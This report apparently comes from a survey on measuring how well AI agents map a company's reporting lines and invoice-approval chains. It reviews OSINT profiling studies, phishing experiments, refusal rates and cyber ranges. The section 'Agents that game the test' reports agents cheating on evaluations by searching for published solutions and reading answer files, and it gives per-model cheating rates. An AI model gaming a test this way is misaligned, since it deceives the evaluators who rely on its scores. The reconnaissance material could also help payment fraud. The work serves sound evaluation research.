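The direction of the grader's errors also matters. Suppose an agent gets 10% of the rules right, and the grader accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong answers. The agent will score 14.5%, nearly 1.5 times its true accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns that model graders sometimes accept incorrect bluffs, and this could easily happen with approval chains. For example, a lenient grader might accept "finance manager" whether the correct answer is the controller, the treasurer or the CFO.

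Most of this is avoidable, because the answers come from a short list. The agent can fill in a fixed table, which a program can compare with the key. *Ko-WideSearch* grades every cell by fixed rules for this reason. *Web2BigTable* (2026) uses exact matches for categories, a tolerance for numbers, and a language model only for free text. A Larkfield test would need a list of accepted synonyms, agreed in advance, such as "finance director" for CFO. An agent that returns an unreadable table would score zero, so the evaluator should report formatting failures separately from wrong or missing answers.

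### Whether the evidence supports the answer

An agent may name the right approver but cite a page that has nothing to do with approval. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues discuss earlier research in which many of the models' statements were not supported by the sources they cited. They recommend checking each statement against its source instead of accepting a link as proof. This check can trace errors such as outdated job affiliations and confusion between people with the same name.

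*CORE* (2026) tests research agents on fixed collections of documents and reports the share of questions they answer correctly and the share of relevant documents they retrieve. If an agent names Larkfield's approvers correctly without opening any of the relevant pages, it guessed or remembered. If it opened all of them and still answered wrongly, the problem is its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues score only the final answer, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

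Retrieving a page doesn't prove that the agent used it. With an invented company, the evaluator can test this by deleting the one page that shows the treasurer is responsible for bank details and running the test again. If the agent still names the treasurer with the same confidence, its answer didn't depend on that page.

Strict evidence checks can also unfairly reject well-supported inferences. For example, a job advertisement and a supplier's guide may together make it very likely that the purchasing head approves invoices, though no page states this. A grader who requires a sentence stating the rule would mark the claim as unsupported, even though the test is meant to measure whether the agent can combine such pages. The answer key should therefore record which sets of pages are sufficient for each answer.

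### Human baselines and time limits

An agent's score is easier to interpret next to people's scores on the same questions. Wong and colleagues gave ten people two table-filling tasks each, with no time limit. They completed four of the twenty tables perfectly (20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 42%), and their F1 for individual cells was 82.4%. Participants could use AI assistants, so these results are a poor estimate of how people do without them. Measuring uplift requires a group that works without AI.

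The figure for the time needed comes from a different exercise, in which annotators spent an average of 2.33 hours and consulted 44 web pages per task. For Larkfield, evaluators should record time and accuracy for the same people and publish the scores they reached after ten minutes, an hour and a day, separately for experienced investigators and beginners.

A perfect score may also be impossible, even for people. Two people who built category trees for *TaxoBench* agreed with each other only about as well as they agreed with the published experts. Unlike a tree of research topics, an organization chart has a correct answer, so people should be able to score higher on it. But if careful people with plenty of time can't find the treasurer's manager, the question probably tests something other than research.

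### Repeated runs and few organizations

The same agent gives different answers from run to run. *WideSearch* ran every system four times and reported both the mean and the best result. For one system, the mean F1 for cells was 62.2% and the best of four was 73.1%. Choosing the best run requires the answer key, which a fraudster doesn't have, so the mean is closer to what a user would get. The best result matters if the user has some way to check the answers. A user could also run the agent several times and keep the most common answer, which an evaluator can score directly.

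More runs don't make up for having few organizations. Questions about one company tend to succeed or fail together, for example because its website is unusually informative. With $N$ companies, $m$ questions each and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers about the same company, the 95% margin of error for a success rate $p$ is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With 20 companies, 20 questions per company and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error would be 4.9 percentage points if the answers were independent. With an assumed correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ between answers about the same company, it rises to 10.7 points. Spreading the same 400 questions over 100 companies lowers it to 6.2. *DeepSearchQA*, with 900 separate questions, had a margin of about three points. A test on five consenting companies could detect a very large difference between two agents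 but not a modest one.

### Agents that game the test

Every measure so far assumes that the agent got its answers by doing the task. Agents sometimes cheat instead, and how often depends greatly on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a 25-scenario test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that month. If the same differences appeared in a Larkfield test, a ranking of agents might largely reflect how readily they look for the answer key.

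Cheating can substantially raise a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. They cheated by searching the web for published solutions and reading answer files in the test's infrastructure. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards the infrastructure. In a test that uses a sealed copy of Larkfield's web pages, the main concern is cheating through the infrastructure.

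The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the test or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to look for cheating in the record of each run, and checks the model's results against examples people have found. Because the model can miss cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds. A Larkfield evaluation could do the same, as long as its rules state plainly what is off limits.

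An agent can also exploit the scoring without breaking a rule by naming all ten employees for every request. This earns an F1 of 0.30, nearly the same as our agent's honest attempt. Limiting the number of names would prevent this but would also reveal how many approvers there are. Reporting precision alongside F1 is simpler, since naming everyone gives a precision of only 0.18.

### The numbers to report

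No single figure can carry all this. An evaluation of how well agents map hierarchies and approval chains should publish at least the following:

- the number of organizations, questions and runs, with results for real and invented organizations kept apart
- precision and recall for people and for direct links, scored by position and by current name
- precision and recall for approvers, and the share of rules that are exactly right
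- the same scores for guessing strategies fixed in advance, and for the model without any documents
- the Brier score beside that of a constant forecast, the AUC of the agent's confidence, and how often it is confident about questions the sources can't settle
- the share of correct claims that the evidence supports, and the number of claims nobody could verify
- scores for people on the same questions, with the time and cost for people and agents
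- a margin of error that treats the organization, not the question, as the unit
- the grader's error rate on a sample that people have checked
- the rates of refusal and cheating, with scores before and after removing the runs in which the agent cheated

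## What agents have been measured doing with public information about people

Nobody appears to have published such numbers for an agent that maps an organization. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which agents built profiles of individuals from the public web. These profiles include some of what an organization chart needs, such as a person's employer and work history, and agents compiling them have to deal with namesakes and outdated pages. But each profile covers one person, while reporting lines and approval rules connect several people. The samples are also small, partly because the subjects have to consent and somebody has to check the facts.

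### Thirty researchers, checked fact by fact

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They randomly picked 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference and asked for their consent. Each system received a person's full name and main affiliation and had to find out as much as it could about them. Annotators checked every fact by hand and removed duplicates. Two annotators labelled the same 30% or so of the sample and agreed on more than 95% of it. Three computer science PhD students did the same research for comparison.

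| System | Minutes per person | Facts per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web search | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.2 | 7.6 | 71% |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 4.6 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and reasoning | 0.6 | 16.9 | 4% |
| The researchers' agent, using GPT-4o | 5.3 | 70.3 | 92% |
| The researchers' agent, using GPT-4.1 | 13.5 | 100.7 | 79% |
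| The researchers' agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9 | 95.9 | 93% |
| PhD students | 18.2 | 15.4 | 100% |

The researchers' agent searches in several rounds and keeps a list of facts, which it corrects as it finds new evidence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 89 correct facts per person and made about 7 mistakes. The students took slightly less time, found 15 facts and made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the Gemini version at under $3 per person.

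The two Gemini rows are the most useful for anyone designing a test. The same model was right 4% of the time with ordinary search and reasoning, and 93% of the time inside the agent. An evaluator who had tried only the ordinary product would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. A low score for mapping Larkfield would likewise mean little unless the evaluator had seriously tried to build a good agent around the model. These models are also old, and current ones would probably do better.

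Without web search, none of GPT-4o's facts were correct and only 7% of Gemini's were, so the agent must have got nearly all of its correct facts from the web, not from memory.

Averaged over four underlying models, the agent was right about 90% of affiliations and 94% of relationships, but only 74% of facts about career history. Accuracy on career history ranged from 50% with GPT-4.1 to 97% with Gemini. This category matters most for an organization chart because it includes who holds which job and since when. The relationships category is less relevant because it combines family, friends and professional contacts. None of the 17 categories covers reporting lines or approval authority.

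Chen and colleagues also sort facts by how much inference they take. Some are stated outright, some follow from the context of a single page, and some require combining several sources. An approval rule would usually be in the last group. In one inference of this kind, the agent used a volunteer's dated posts to work out their weekly travel routine and estimate their wealth, and the volunteer confirmed both. The published accuracy figures are broken down by topic and model, not by amount of inference, so it is unclear how often agents get such inferences right.

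Researchers are easy to profile because they have university pages, publication lists and named co-authors, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose them. A company's payables clerk may have no public profile. To test the agent on other people, Chen and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers with varied occupations and ages. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per volunteer, a third fewer than for the conference authors.

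Accuracy, however, rose from 79% to 92% with the same model, most likely because different people checked the facts. The volunteers checked facts about themselves, so they could confirm things that an annotator could not have verified. They may also have been more lenient, or easier to research. The 13-point difference is larger than most of the differences between models that a test would try to detect. The volunteers also accepted only 70% of the web pages the agent collected, so some correct facts probably came with a bad source.

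### A person with more time

The PhD students appeared slower and less productive than the agent, but they spent only 18 minutes on each person. Lin and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, compared an agent with an analyst who could keep working until the profile seemed complete. Their agent started with only a name and used open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download and run. It was limited to public sources such as university pages and professional profiles, and could not use leaks or data brokers. Ten people consented to the research and reviewed the list of correct answers about themselves.

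| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Contradictory fields | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 81% | 73% | 0.77 | 18% | 1.5 |
| Agent without the clean-up step | 67% | 70% | 0.68 | 42% | 2.0 |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 0.94 | 0% | 4.2 |

Here the person did better on everything except time. The analyst worked almost 14 times as long as Chen and colleagues' students, which may account for much of the reversal. The answer list may also have contributed. It seems to have started from a manual search that the subjects then corrected, so it could be missing true facts that only the agent found. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, counted the facts each system found but didn't know how many there were to find, so they couldn't measure recall.

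Together, the two results suggest that an agent gathers more in the first 15 minutes, but a patient person ends up with fewer mistakes. Neither result settles whether agents or people are better at this. Which advantage matters more depends on how many targets the user has.

The clean-up step is the part of the San Diego work most relevant to organizations. It merges duplicate entries, recognizes different names for the same thing and chooses between conflicting values. Without it, recall was only 3 points lower, but precision was 14 points lower and contradictions more than doubled. The agent had already found most of the facts, but it had trouble working out which of them belonged together and were still true.

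Lin and colleagues traced errors to people sharing a name, out-of-date affiliations, and conflicting records of where someone had studied. One affiliation with a start-up appeared only in a repost, and the agent couldn't confirm it. These problems multiply when an agent builds an organization chart, because it has to reconcile conflicting pages about every employee.

The percentages are rough because ten people is a very small sample, and Lin and colleagues describe their findings as qualitative. They call the subjects members of their team in some places and volunteers in others. Recruitment was difficult because people were wary of having public information about them collected in one place. An evaluator recruiting whole companies should expect the same reaction.

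### What the agent knew at the start

Published accuracy figures for this kind of research range from about 80% to 97%. The agents had very different amounts of help, so the figures are not a reliable ranking of them.

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) reports the highest figure, an F1 of 97.3% for extracting stated facts. Casoria and Romano recruited 14 cybersecurity professionals from their own network, all of whom had to have public Facebook and LinkedIn profiles, and the agent worked from those pages. This was mostly a reading task, since the agent didn't have to find the right person among people with the same name. The agent also inferred things the participants hadn't stated, such as their communication style and career trajectory. Participants reviewed the reports about themselves and rated these inferences 4.73 out of 5 on average. Such ratings are weaker evidence than checked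 facts, because people may agree with a description that would fit many of their colleagues equally well.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly through universities. Participants stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made it easy for a GPT-4o agent to identify even those with common names. The agent usually stopped after reading two to five sources. The information it gathered was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and its profiles were inaccurate for 4% of participants.

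| Study | People | What the agent started with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casoria and Romano | 14 | The person's public profiles | F1 of 97.3% for stated facts |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | Name, affiliation and field | 88% of cases accurate and useful |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | Name and affiliation | 93% of facts correct with the best model |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 | Name | 81% of facts correct |

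The three figures for individual facts fall as the agent gets less help, as expected, although the models, subjects and markers also changed. The 88% isn't comparable with them because it describes whole cases. Suppose a profile contains 96 facts, each with an independent 93% chance of being right. It will contain about seven errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in a thousand. A marker who rejected any profile with an error would call nearly all such profiles inaccurate, while a lenient marker would call most of them accurate and useful.

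Heiding and colleagues' 4% also represents very few people. They needed profiles only for the two groups that received AI-written emails, about half of the participants, so the 4% is two people if it refers to those groups and four if it refers to everyone. To estimate the time saved, they wrote four profiles by hand and compared the times. Four profiles are enough to show that manual research is slower, but not to measure how much slower it is for different kinds of people.

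*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a later paper on a related task, overstates the 88% result when it cites the experiment as producing profiles that were "comprehensive for 88% of targets". The original figure was for accurate and useful information, which can be far from comprehensive. A profile that includes three true facts and misses thirty may be good enough for writing an email, but it would be a poor basis for an organization chart.

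That later paper studies an even harder task, in which the agent receives a pseudonymous profile instead of a name and searches the web to try to identify the real person. According to the abstract, the agent reproduced earlier identifications in minutes per target, compared with hours for a dedicated human investigator. This is good evidence that agents can link scattered traces to one person, which an agent mapping Larkfield would also have to do. It is weaker evidence about research skill, because the model may have seen some of the source material during training. By the paper's own account, this is hard to rule out.

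In *When LLMs Go Online* (2024), Kim and colleagues studied how language models with web access could collect personal data. Asia Business Daily reported that their agents reached "up to 95.9% accuracy", which is the best result, not the average. Chen and colleagues describe the work as focusing on basic identifiers such as names and email addresses. An agent can guess an email address from a name without learning anything about the person's job.

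### Clicks are a different measurement

Heiding and colleagues also used the profiles in an email experiment. They sent each participant one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked on a link. Generic messages got clicks from 12% of recipients. Messages written by human experts and fully automated messages each got clicks from 54%, and automated messages that a person had adjusted got clicks from 56%.

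Those click rates don't measure how accurate the profiles were, so the 54% doesn't prove that agents do good research. They also don't show that detailed profiles helped. The human experts wrote one message for their whole group of about 25 people, using little more than the fact that the recipients were students or researchers. The automated messages drew on individual profiles and did no better. With groups this small, the difference between two click rates near 54% has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

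Persuasive messages can also be full of invented details. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users but did not send them to those users. The posts contained eight or nine distinct named people, places and other entities per user on average, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them made up. Typically, only one or two details in an email came from the user's own posts, partly because the researchers had told the models to build each message around a single piece of context. People who rated the emails still found them less suspicious than real phishing messages.

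A test of organizational mapping should therefore score the agent's map. If an evaluator judged an agent by whether its message fooled Larkfield's clerk, an agent that had invented a plausible story could score as well as one that knew the approval rules.

### When a model refuses

Lin and colleagues also asked commercial assistants, including Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research, to compile profiles from a name. The assistants often refused, though the paper gives no count. The researchers' own agent, using different models, did compile profiles. They rightly conclude that a refusal shouldn't be taken as evidence that the task is infeasible, but their comparison can't show what the refusing models could have done.

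Chen and colleagues can show this because they used the same models in several settings. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | No search | Search | Search and reasoning | Deep research product | The researchers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | not tested | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | not tested | 30% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

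Gemini's deep research product refused every request, while the same model inside the researchers' agent found more correct facts than any other system in the comparison. By contrast, GPT-4o refused most often inside the agent. Each model's refusal rate varied with the setup. The researchers used the developers' APIs for runs without search and the public websites for runs with search or reasoning, which may explain some of this variation.

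Refusals can distort a capability score considerably. If an agent answers correctly with probability $a$ when it attempts a question, and refuses a share $r$ of questions, then counting refusals as failures gives a score of

$$S = (1-r)\,a.$$

An agent that refuses 30% of questions ($r = 0.3$) and answers 80% of the rest correctly ($a = 0.8$) scores 0.56. A later version that is no more capable but refuses nothing would score 0.80, and a chart of the two scores would look like rapid progress. Reporting $a$ and $r$ separately prevents that mistake, but $a$ may still look too high if the agent refuses the harder or more sensitive questions.

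Instructions don't reliably fix this, either. Chen and colleagues added a standing instruction to refuse work that profiles private individuals. They tested it with four models at four stages of their agent's work, with roughly 400 to 600 trials per stage. It blocked 6.88% of GPT-4o's attempts at one stage and none in the other 15 combinations of model and stage. In Heiding and colleagues' earlier experiment, the models never refused to gather information about a participant, although the researchers encountered safeguards elsewhere in the project.

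These refusal rates should not be applied to organizations, because asking for everything about a named private individual resembles stalking, while asking for the name of a company's treasurer resembles ordinary business research. Models might refuse requests about companies much less often, or only when the request mentions payment limits, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### How much do agents make up?

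A profile may contain an incorrect fact because the agent read an old page, confused two people or invented the fact. Each problem has a different remedy. A user can catch an old fact by checking its date, but may find nothing to check an invented one against.

In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in July 2026. More than twenty named hallucination, where language models state things that have no basis, as a concern, but only one had measured it from start to finish in a system built for OSINT. That system looked up documents before answering, and its hallucination rate was 4%, under conditions that Palmieri and colleagues call favourable and impossible to reproduce. They also found no open benchmark shared across the field, which is why every study described above has its own subjects,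 markers and definition of a fact.

The survey contains less relevant evidence than its total of 74 studies suggests. Fourteen of them are about unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery, and the finding about hallucination rests on the 48 papers that the reviewers coded in full. The reviewers selected the papers by hand, so they could have missed a measurement. But the profiling studies have the same gap that the reviewers describe. Chen and colleagues report how many facts were wrong, and Lin and colleagues report how many were right, but neither group separates invented facts from outdated or misattributed ones.

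Some of the studies come close to measuring how often models invent facts about people. Without web access, GPT-4o gave nearly four facts about each researcher and DeepSeek V3 gave about three, all of them wrong. Most were probably invented, since the models had no page to misread, although a few may have been true of a namesake in the training data. In the San Diego study, the cited sources failed to support 17% of the agent's claims. That isn't a rate of invention either, because an unsupported claim can still be true. Claims that the sources do support can also be years out of date.

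Using an invented company would make it straightforward to measure how often an agent makes things up, because the evaluator can compare each wrong answer with the pages the agent opened. Suppose the agent says the CFO must approve invoices above $5,000. If that figure is in an old leaked table the agent read, the agent repeated an outdated fact. If the agent says $25,000 and no page contains or implies that number, it made the number up. The evaluator can classify every wrong name, link and rule this way and report the rate of made-up answers alongside precision.

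Palmieri and colleagues add that researchers have tested OSINT agents only in benign conditions, where nobody was trying to mislead them. But a company's security team could list a fictitious finance manager on its website to detect fraudsters, and an agent that trusted every staff page would report that person as an approver.

### From people to an organization

One demonstration did try to map a hierarchy. *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, by Huq and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, describes a tool that collects the public posts of a company's leaders and writes a profile of each. It also arranges the leaders in a "perceived organizational structure" based on job titles and roles. One researcher built the tool with an AI coding assistant in a little over 24 hours. Processing a whole leadership team, including drafting messages to its members, took less than 30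 minutes.

The demonstration shows that producing something that looks like an organization chart is now quick and cheap, but not that the chart is right. Huq and Sancho don't report how accurate the hierarchy was, even though one of their examples was their own employer and they could presumably have compared the result with the real chart.

The method could also easily miss three of Larkfield's four approvers, because it searches only for directors, vice presidents and chiefs. Huq and Sancho's tool then tailors its messages to each person's "perceived authority", which it takes from their place in the hierarchy. At Larkfield, it would assign the most authority to the CEO, who approves no invoices.

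Casoria and Romano list 38 intelligence capabilities, including analysing a group's internal hierarchy and leadership roles, but their experiment covers only profiles of individuals. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* warns that hostile groups could identify important employees and decision makers, but it doesn't measure whether an agent can tell who the decision makers are.

Mapping Larkfield requires several skills, and the evidence is strongest for finding out where a known person works and what they have done. That evidence mostly concerns people with extensive public records. Researchers have also tested whether agents can tell one person's traces from another's, and the San Diego results suggest that agents were weak at this in early 2026, at least with the models tested. Finding everyone who works at a company is a different task from researching a person the evaluator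 names, and none of these studies measures what share of its staff an agent can find.

Agents have been shown inferring people's rank, but their accuracy hasn't been scored. Inferring reporting lines and approval rules has been neither demonstrated nor scored, and good results on profiles are a poor guide to how well agents would do it. An agent could get 95% of the facts about each of Larkfield's ten employees right and still send a $50,000 invoice to the wrong three people, because the rule for who approves it isn't a fact about any one employee.

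The studies also don't show whether an agent recognizes when public sources can't answer a question. Lin and colleagues' agent marked the unconfirmed start-up affiliation as low confidence, which is encouraging, but this is only one case. Profiling studies rarely require this skill, because an agent that can't find someone's job history can report their publications instead. An agent asked who approves a particular payment can't substitute another fact, so it must either admit it doesn't know or guess.

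## What existing cyber test suites and developers' reports cover

AI developers and government institutes already test how well language models can attack computer systems. The published descriptions of these tests don't mention approval-chain mapping. Because reconnaissance is the first stage of an attack, these tests are where approval-chain mapping would most likely have been scored as part of a larger test. But reconnaissance in them nearly always means finding out about machines, and most of the tests don't score it separately. Knowing a company's whole approval chain would usually not improve an agent's score.

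### Google DeepMind's fifty challenges

Evaluators often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran 50 of them in 2025. The security company Pattern Labs had written the challenges and kept them private, so the model was unlikely to have seen solutions in training. For each challenge, the model received a goal and a description of the environment, and it had 30 turns in which to type one command each.

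Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate by skill was 40% for operational security (such as avoiding detection), 30% for malware development, 11.11% for information gathering and reconnaissance, and 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are only of historical interest because the model is long out of date.

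The label of the information-gathering group includes OSINT, network reconnaissance and deciding which finds matter most. Under reconnaissance, DeepMind's published list of techniques has active scanning, gathering information about individual computers, web exploration, network reconnaissance and discovering network credentials. The list does not include MITRE's technique for researching an organization and its staff roles, which suggests that DeepMind did not measure anything close to organizational research.

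Rodriguez and colleagues call the list representative, so one of the challenges may still have involved a staff page. But the OSINT part has no score of its own, and the score for the whole group probably rests on very few challenges. A rate of 11.11% could come from one success in nine attempts, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 44%. The paper's own record of AI misuse includes research into a target organization's personnel, so attackers are interested in staff even if the challenges omit staff roles.

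DeepMind's format would also need to change to accommodate a test like Larkfield. Gemini had 30 commands for an entire challenge, whereas people filling in tables from the web in Wong and colleagues' study consulted 44 pages per task on average. One command can fetch several pages, but 30 commands still leave little room for following up a name or checking a date.

### Simulated companies without employees

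A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the steps run from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The objective is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering among the skills required, and none of these depends on who may approve a payment.

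Although its first step is described as "initial" reconnaissance, the range starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies "where access to a network has been gained". A map of the organization would be most useful before that point, because knowing whom to deceive, and who can authorize a new account, would help an attacker mainly in gaining access.

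| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, version tested first | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved |
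| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run |

The two versions of Mythos Preview share a name, and AISI notes that later iterations of a model can noticeably change estimates of its capabilities. A score for approval-chain mapping would need the same caution, because a product name doesn't identify exactly what the evaluator tested.

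The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones over ten attempts, and finished all 32 in three of them. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, so they probably didn't fail at early reconnaissance. But an agent has to look around again whenever it reaches a new part of the network, and the published average doesn't show where each attempt ended.

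Zero Energy is a harder range, meant to test whether models can find and exploit a path into a company network where nobody has intentionally planted one (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the setup. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has separate corporate, management and research sections. The models started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login. AISI told them only to recover the research section's built-in administrator password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

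Reconnaissance in Zero Energy means working out which services are running and how they behave. The models did this by studying network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. Zorz reports, citing AISI's own list of caveats, that the network has no real users. The administrator is an account without a person behind it, so the company has no managers or approval chains to map.

Some of this skill would probably carry over to Larkfield. According to Zorz, the models combined what they had learned from several systems, and an agent has to combine a job advertisement with a supplier guide in much the same way. But the models also designed experiments to test their hypotheses. When an attempt on a computer fails, the agent learns that its idea was wrong and can try another. GPT-6.2 Astra kept this up for 15.4 hours in its median run. An agent restricted to open sources can't test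 the hypothesis that Larkfield's controller approves invoices, because it gets no feedback when it is wrong. It has to decide how much the available pages support, and when to stop.

How AISI built Zero Energy is more useful to a designer of organizational tests than the scores are. People building a cyber range can plant weaknesses in it, much as people inventing a company can plant clues. To avoid that, AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, had the National Cyber Security Centre help review the security architecture, and left the models to find their own way in. A Larkfield team could likewise ask people who publish corporate web pages for a living to review the invented pages, without telling them the test questions.

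Despite careful review, a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. A similar mistake at Larkfield might be leaving an approver's name in a document's file properties. Evaluators should therefore check the pages beforehand and also read how agents reached their correct answers.

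### Why the suites favour machines

The XBOW benchmark is a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each containing a flag that an agent can reach only by completing the attack. This makes results easy to mark and, according to *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of AI agents that test websites for weaknesses, removes any ambiguity about false positives. An agent that reports a break-in that never happened can't supply the flag, however convincing its report, because the flag is a random string it has never seen.

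DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if the flag appeared in the model's command, the command's output or the model's answer. If the flag were the name of Larkfield's treasurer, an agent could pass by listing all ten employees, or by opening the staff page without noticing who on it mattered. So a test designer adding approval chains to an existing suite couldn't simply replace the flag string with a name.

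Automatic marking is a weaker reason than it first appears, since a program can also mark answers against a fixed table of approvers. The harder part is creating a company to test on. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) notes that real security tests involve social engineering, reconnaissance of many targets and complicated business logic, none of which is easy to replicate, and that commercial testers' reports are confidential. A researcher can download a vulnerable web application and run a thousand identical copies, but an approval chain is business logic that can't be downloaded in this way. The company generators that appeared in 2026 have made this less of an obstacle.

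Multiple-choice tests take even less work to mark. CyberMetric uses them to test general security knowledge, and MITRE's OCCULT includes a set about attackers' tactics. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that it is difficult to write such questions so that they resist memorization and still reflect real attacks. For approval chains, a general question such as "Who usually grants access to a company's finance system?" has a reasonable textbook answer that may be wrong at Larkfield. Offering four names for a particular company would make the question specific, but it would also give the agent a list of candidates and a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly if it had found nothing.

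Part of Meta's CyberSecEval 3 tests persuasion by having a model write phishing messages to simulated victims. The evaluator picks the victim, so the model doesn't need to find out who handles payments or whose name would persuade that person. A model could therefore score very well without showing that it can work out an approval chain.

Developers of technical suites may leave out research on organizations without thinking it unimportant. *Baselines Before Architecture* calls XBOW a standardized benchmark and no substitute for real security testing, in which reconnaissance can matter as much as exploitation. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* similarly treats its benchmark results as measures of particular technical skills. It is a mistake to read a total score from such a suite as a measure of everything an attacker does.

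### Scoring reconnaissance apart from exploitation

When reconnaissance is the first of several dependent steps, an agent that fails at it can't show what it could have done next. Scoring only the final flag hides the most, because an agent that does everything except submit the flag scores the same as one that does nothing. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found only four benchmarks that give credit for individual stages or milestones. The Last Ones also gives partial credit, with its 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Partial credit shows how far an agent got, but not whether an agent stuck at step 10 could have completed step 20.

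In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 70 web applications with known flaws. Each agent had to identify the flaw in an application, and if it failed, the researchers gave it the correct identifier and let it continue. They scored each agent separately on the share of flaws it identified and the share it exploited. Reconnaissance here again concerns software, since the correct answer is a flaw's catalogue number.

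Five agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, attempted the same 50 of these targets with and without a knowledge base of verified information about exploits. The results below are averages over the five agents.

| | Flaws identified | Flaws exploited, with the identifier supplied if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the knowledge base | 54% | 57% |
| With the knowledge base | 87% | 75% |

The results from Yu and colleagues don't support a general claim that agents are bad at finding things out. Without the knowledge base, agents scored almost the same on reconnaissance and exploitation, and with it they did better at reconnaissance. Yu and colleagues conclude that reconnaissance is the bottleneck because agents exploited up to 90% of flaws but identified only about 50%. However, the 90% comes from the best agent with the knowledge base, and the 50% comes from agents without it.

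They do support separate scoring. Without the knowledge base, Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify a flaw but exploited it once given the identifier. If all 51 came from the five-agent comparison, which had 250 runs per condition, a test that stopped at the first failure would have recorded 91 successes (36%) instead of 142 (57%).

Evidence from other suites on which stage is weakest is also inconclusive. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes stage-by-stage results with an overall mean of 0.41. The weakest stages were deciding how to attack and generating the exploit, at about 0.25 each. Mythos Preview's failed attempts on The Last Ones also got well beyond the opening steps. Which stage limits an agent probably depends on the target and on how much help the evaluator provides, so a figure from web applications shouldn't be used to estimate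 how well agents can identify staff and their signing limits.

The method carries over better than the numbers. For example, an agent might get 20% of the approval rules right when it starts from nothing, 30% when the evaluator supplies the correct organization chart, and 90% when the evaluator also supplies the pages that settle the rules. This agent reasons well about approvals but struggles to find the right pages, and having the correct chart helps it only a little. The 20% score alone would have suggested that the agent didn't understand how companies approve payments, and someone might have relied on that apparent weakness until a better search tool let the agent find the pages.

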